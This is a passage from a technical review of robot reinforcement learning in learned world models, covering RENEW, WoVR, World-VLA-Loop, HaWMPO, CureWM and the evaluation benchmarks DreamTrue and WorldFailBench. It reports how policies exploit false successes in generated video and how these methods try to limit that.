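$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and the method takes the probability that an annotator prefers $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ to be

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma) - \ell(\sigma'))}} .$$

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences more probable. Suppose an agent walks into a wall, and the model gives it a 0.6 probability of passing through and a 0.4 probability of staying put. For a single step, the formula gives a 40% chance that the annotator prefers the outcome where the agent stays put. If the annotator does prefer it, training shifts probability from passing through to staying put.

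A label of this kind contains at most one bit, while a real transition reveals the whole next state. A model trained from scratch needed about a million labels to reach errors comparable to those of a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and concentrates the comparisons where the members of an ensemble disagree. It samples starting states in proportion to the disagreement and chooses actions at random, then measures the disagreement again after each round of training.

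On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% with RENEW, but only to 93.2% with unfocused comparisons. The advantage was smaller on 20 × 20 mazes, at 94.9% against 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 unfocused labels made the model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that unfocused training overwrites predictions that were already correct.

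On two control tasks with continuous states, focused comparisons gave higher errors than unfocused ones when each query compared two candidates. Both candidates come from the same narrow normal distribution, so they are often hard to tell apart, and disagreement is a noisier sign of error there. People would also struggle to correct errors like those in the drag example, where the vehicle moves plausibly but too fast.

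In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics, rather than a person, labelled each pair by choosing the prediction closer to the real next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore describe the training as a diluted form of supervised learning. Each comparison covered a single transition, and human annotators would make mistakes that the program did not.

The study also measured only prediction error and uncertainty. It did not train policies in the repaired models or test their returns, so its evidence that RENEW reduces exploitation is indirect. In a maze, a planner may still be able to exploit the model if even one gap remains in a wall.

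## Robot policies trained in learned video models

Most of the models described so far predict a few dozen numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Robotics researchers now run the same loop with world models that predict video. The policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. VLAs usually learn by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them further, but on a physical robot someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, and a bad movement can damage the hardware.

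A video generator trained on varied footage contains a lot of information about how objects look and move. Developers add the robot's actions as an input and fine-tune the generator on robot recordings, often a few thousand trajectories or fewer. This is little data for a model with billions of parameters, and much of it comes from one policy attempting a few tasks.

### Generated frames and declared success

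Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, train a policy as follows:

1. The policy receives an image and an instruction and chooses a short sequence of actions.
2. The world model, a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, draws the frames that should follow.
3. The policy receives the newest frames and acts again, until the imagined episode ends.
4. A small classifier examines the generated frames and gives a reward of 1 if the task looks complete and 0 otherwise.
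5. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several such rollouts and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

GRPO measures each rollout's reward $R_i$ against the mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

The policy can exploit errors in both the world model and the classifier. The world model can generate false frames, such as a banana rising with a gripper that missed it. The classifier can label a task successful when the frames show it unfinished.

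Suppose all eight rollouts in a group would fail on the real robot, but the video shows one of them succeeding. That rollout gets an advantage $A_i$ of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, so the update strongly reinforces a failed attempt. If the video showed all eight succeeding, the rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from the group. False successes therefore affect the GRPO update only when they occur in some of the group's rollouts but not all.

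### Why the models imagine success

People record demonstrations for robots to imitate, so most recordings show the task going well. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that such data may not force a model to pay attention to the actions. Suppose that the action in the data is always the same function of the situation, $a = \pi(x)$. For any predictor $f(x, a)$, define another that ignores the action:

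$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

The two make identical predictions on every training example, so they have the same training loss. A trained network won't necessarily behave like $h$, but the data doesn't rule that out.

In the drag example, if the driver always set the throttle to half the speed, the formula $v' = 1.5v - 0.1v^2$ would fit the records exactly, even though it has no throttle term. At speed 1 with the throttle released, this model predicts a speed of 1.4 at the next step, while the real vehicle slows to 0.9. Similarly, a video model trained only on firm grasps can learn to predict that objects rise whenever the arm does.

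Xu and colleagues tested whether a video world model predicts success for actions that fail on a physical robot, using a Franka arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They adapted Ctrl-World, a released video world model, to the scene using only successful demonstrations, then gave it action sequences that had failed on the robot. In 65 of 71 cases, the predicted outcome was closer to an image of success than to an image of the actual failure. This measure somewhat overstates how often the model wrongly predicts success. In a separate set of 15 failures, 13 predictions counted as successes by this measure, but most human raters saw success in only eight.

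Video models mispredict more than failed grasps. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained six video models on expert demonstrations in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. It compared the gripper's path in each video with its path when the simulator executed the same actions. All six models did worse on actions that an expert would not have taken, including those of learned policies. Some videos were visibly distorted, but others looked plausible and showed the wrong movement. Training on a wider range of simulated actions reduced the error of all six models.

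Xu and colleagues' remedy, CureWM, supplies the missing comparisons. It alters successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early, carries out the altered actions, and trains the model on the results, including altered attempts that still succeeded. In two tests on the Franka arm, the number of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from 27 to 10 out of 30.

They also compared sources of failure data on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Their model assigns each action sequence a value meant to reflect its chance of success. After training on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, the model valued successful actions 0.124 higher on average than failing ones. With 140 new failures from a policy, the difference was only 0.014. The test also consisted of altered demonstrations, which favoured the first source.

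A less optimistic model does not always predict better. On LIBERO's long tasks, the released model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave a low value to nearly all successes. Better predictions don't guarantee better control either. In a kitchen simulator, training on the data that most increased the difference in value between successes and failures reduced successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30. The network in that test also chooses the robot's actions, so retraining it changed the policy as well as the predictions.

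### WoVR

WoVR, released in February 2026, is designed to limit the effect of the world model's inevitable errors on the policy. Its first safeguard is to keep the video stable. The model always receives the first frame of the episode and the four most recent ones, so the layout of the scene drifts less easily. Training adds slight noise to the recent frames to prepare the model for its own imperfect output.

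The second safeguard is to start some rollouts partway through an episode, as MBPO does. WoVR starts them from recorded frames shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail. Jiang and colleagues choose one such point per task and use it for every trajectory. GRPO averages each rollout's contribution over its steps up to the first success, so a step counts for more in a short rollout than in a long one.

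Third, WoVR refits the world model after the policy has changed, much like Ross and Bagnell's data aggregation, except that it does so only once. The original policy collects 1,500 trajectories, and WoVR trains the policy in a model fitted to them. The improved policy then collects another 1,000 trajectories for the refit, and training continues in the updated model.

Jiang and colleagues tested these choices on two of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, with a policy that had imitated a single demonstration of each task. As with MuJoCo earlier, LIBERO's simulator here stands in for the real world:

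| World model's training data | Rollouts from critical moments | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 trajectories from the old policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the old policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the old policy and 1,000 from the new | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 from the old policy and 1,000 from the new | Yes | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 trajectories from the old policy added only 1.7 points. A set of 2,500 trajectories that included 1,000 from the updated policy gave 5 points more than 2,500 from the old policy alone. The source of the data therefore mattered more than the amount, as the theory of coverage predicts.

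In the training curves, success in the generated videos could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, but the two agreed more closely after the refit. Kurutach and colleagues saw a similar gap with Swimmer, but there the real return fell. In LIBERO, most of the improvement, from 50.0% to 75.8%, came without any refit, so the policy still benefited greatly from training in a world model with exploitable errors.

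Across all four sets of tasks, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO, with the same 2,500 trajectories and no world model, reached 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in generated video without WoVR's safeguards, reached 50.9%. On the longest tasks, WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%, while WMPO brought no improvement. The differences were smaller for a policy that had imitated all the demonstrations, whose success rate WoVR raised from 88.1% to 96.0%.

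WoVR also worked on physical robots, in tests of 30 trials per task. Average success on three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka Panda arm, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. A stronger starting policy on the same arm improved from 34.4% to 56.7%.

To save effort, Jiang and colleagues did not refit the world models on the new policy's data in their experiments with physical robots. They instead trained each model on attempts by several versions of the policy, saved at different stages of imitation learning, so that the training data covered a wider range of behaviour from the start. The evidence for refitting therefore comes only from simulation.

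Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is mostly empirical. They have no formal account of how errors in the video affect the policy, and no bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. They also tested only tabletop tasks. Longer tasks would give errors more time to accumulate, and robots that move around would introduce changing viewpoints.

### Near misses and a second round

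In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) focus on attempts that almost succeed, which video models often mistake for successes. They first trained a world model on 35,000 simulated recordings of successes and failures from 23 tasks, then adapted it to each new task with roughly 50 successes and 50 near misses.

Their model also predicts the reward itself. A small network reads the internal representation from which the model draws the frames, and training penalises errors in both:

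$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_t (\hat{r}_t - r_t)^2 .$$

Since the two predictions share most of their parameters, learning to tell success from failure can also improve the video. Liu and colleagues removed each ingredient in turn and checked how often the outcome in the video matched the real one:

| Version | LIBERO task 1 | LIBERO task 2 | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
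| Full model | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| No reward prediction | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| No near misses | 60% | 66% | 54% |

A reward predictor that shares a representation with the video model offers little independent protection against false frames. If the video wrongly shows a grasp succeeding, the predicted reward will probably be wrong too.

Liu and colleagues saw a policy exploit this model on a physical robot that had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube. The world model had not captured the small differences in position that make this fail. Liu and colleagues added recordings of that policy to the data, refitted the model and trained again. The resulting policy pushed the cube more accurately.

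Over the two rounds, success on the cube task rose from 26.7% to 40.0% and then 53.3%, with 30 physical trials each time. On a task with a cup, it rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then 50.0%. Each round restarted training from the original imitation policy, so the second gain didn't come from training the same policy for longer. But the second world model was trained on more data as well as newer data, and Liu and colleagues didn't run the control used in WoVR, which trains the world model on the same amount of data from the old policy.

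Training is still slow, at 25 to 35 hours per run, and the method is limited to short tasks because the video deteriorates badly after about 300 frames. Liu and colleagues therefore left out LIBERO's long tasks.

### Down-weighting doubtful rollouts

Another team kept WoVR's type of world model but gave less credit for successes in unreliable video. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a network to give each short clip a score $H$ between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a less reliable prediction. The target for this score comes from generating video for recorded actions and comparing it with what the camera saw. It combines the appearance of objects, depth, motion and image quality. During policy training, no real video is available for comparison, so the network estimates the score from the clip, the actions and earlier images. The program then reduces the reward:

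$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R .$$

MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, whereas HaWMPO multiplies the reward by a factor, so a clip with no reward is unaffected. GRPO's normalisation also limits the effect of this multiplication. If a group contains a single imagined success, reducing its reward from 1 to 0.76 reduces the group's standard deviation by the same proportion, so the success's advantage stays at 2.47.

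The method helps when there is a reliable success to compare against. Suppose that two of eight rollouts succeed in the video, a reliable one with a score of 0 and a doubtful one with a score of 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the reliable rollout's advantage rises from 1.62 to 1.89 and the doubtful one's falls from 1.62 to 1.31, so the update still reinforces both. With $\alpha = 1$, the doubtful rollout's advantage falls to 0.14.

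On three sets of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO averaged 63.7% success, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the refit and 48.7% for imitation alone. It did better than that version of WoVR on two sets but slightly worse on the third, at 61.6% against 64.0%. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1 increased HaWMPO's result on the third set to 66.2%, so the right amount of caution again depended on the task.

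The score agreed well with human judgement. Chen and colleagues had people label 50 clips, 18 of which contained false predictions. Given one false clip and one accurate clip, the network scored the false one higher 94% of the time. Image quality alone identified the false clip only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is little evidence that the events in it are correct. These figures don't show how reliable the score remains when a policy trains against it. In Lu and colleagues' tests, other measures of uncertainty became less reliable on policies that had learned to exploit the model.

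### Results on physical robots

Each of these methods has improved an imitation policy on real hardware. Chen and colleagues developed a related method, WorldSync, alongside their test of whether video models follow actions. It trains the video model on pairs of recordings that start from the same scene but contain different actions, and penalises the model if the difference between its two predictions doesn't match the difference between the real outcomes. A model that ignores the actions would predict the same outcome for both recordings.

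| Method | Robot | Tasks | Trials per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | Franka Panda | 3 | 30 | 51% | 80% |
| WoVR | AgileX Piper | 3 | 30 | 16% | 29% |
| World-VLA-Loop, two rounds | Franka | 2 | 30 | 20% | 52% |
| HaWMPO | G1 humanoid | 2 | 20 | 68% | 80% |
| WorldSync, one or two rounds | three platforms | 4 | 25 | 59% | 78% |

The tasks and starting policies differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. The numbers of trials are also small. On the G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and WoVR in 29 of 40, a difference that could easily be chance.

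Chen and colleagues also ran their robot tests with a version of Ctrl-World trained mainly on expert demonstrations. Training in this model raised average success over the four tasks only from 59% to 61%. Success at putting two pens into a holder fell from 72% to 64%, a difference of two trials out of 25, which is too few to show that the training did harm. WorldSync reached 88% on the same task. The two models differ in design as well as data, so the comparison doesn't isolate what made WorldSync better.

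### Video models as policy evaluators

Developers also use video models to test finished policies. They run several policies in the model, without using a robot, and choose the one that succeeds most often. If the model predicts success too often, weak policies will score too high.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce this bias without recording new failures. They alter recorded movements and have their world model generate several videos of each altered movement. A second network, trained on human labels of defects, scores the videos, and reinforcement learning trains the world model to produce higher-scoring ones. The share of videos in which people found an implausible interaction, such as an object rising without a grip, fell from 48% to 6%. However, the scoring network assesses only whether a video looks physically possible, so it may give a high score to a convincing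 grasp that the real gripper would have missed.

Li and colleagues then compared how well DreamTrue and Ctrl-World evaluate policies. Four policies made a total of 240 attempts at three RoboTwin tasks in the simulator, and each world model generated a video of every attempt from the recorded actions. People judged whether the videos showed success. Ctrl-World's estimated success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and DreamTrue's by 7.1. Of the 144 attempts that had failed in the simulator, 26 looked successful in Ctrl-World's videos and 12 in DreamTrue's. Because the actions were already recorded, the policies never responded to generated frames, and a false frame couldn't lead them into further mistakes.

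*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, because the policies act on the generated video. In its RoboTwin experiments, five policies attempted 20 tasks in the simulator and in seven world models. For each task, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the policies' success rates in each model and in the simulator. The best model, DW05, had an average correlation of 0.60 across tasks, and the averages for the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave a correlation of 0.94, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

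Even DW05 was poor at showing where policies fail. Zhang and colleagues compared how often each policy failed at each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, and found that DW05's failure rates had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the simulator's. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator's episodes. In one world model, the figure was 6%, and most failures happened later, when the policy placed the block, so a developer who trusted the video would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

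The models also underestimated how much small changes to a scene affect performance. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 points between the two. The seven world models predicted too small a difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the models predicted a fall of only 20 points, and four predicted a rise.

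### Ranking policies and training them

A world model that ranks a fixed set of policies correctly may still be unsuitable for training one. The policies in these tests learned without the world model, so any false successes they produce in it are accidental, but training a policy inside the model selects for false successes.

DreamTrue showed 12 failed attempts as successes and 11 successful attempts as failures. These errors nearly cancelled, so its estimated success rate was 40.4%, against a true rate of 40.0%. Policy training, however, would reinforce only the false successes. If every failed attempt came to resemble those 12, the predicted success rate would rise to about 95% while the real rate stayed at 40%.

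A learned video model can rank policies correctly until one of them learns to exploit the model's errors. Suppose a flaw in the model turns failure into success in 1% of episodes for each of five policies. All five estimated success rates are then one percentage point too high, but their order is correct. A policy trained in the model can learn to use the flaw in every episode, and no test on the original five would reveal this.

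A direct test for exploitation is to train a policy in the model and compare its imagined success with its real success as training proceeds. WoVR plots this comparison in simulation. The real-robot experiments mostly report success before and after training, which shows whether the policy improved but not how far the model overestimated its success. *WorldFailBench* trains no policies. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether their repaired models rank policies better, and using one to choose among candidate actions brought no statistically clear benefit.
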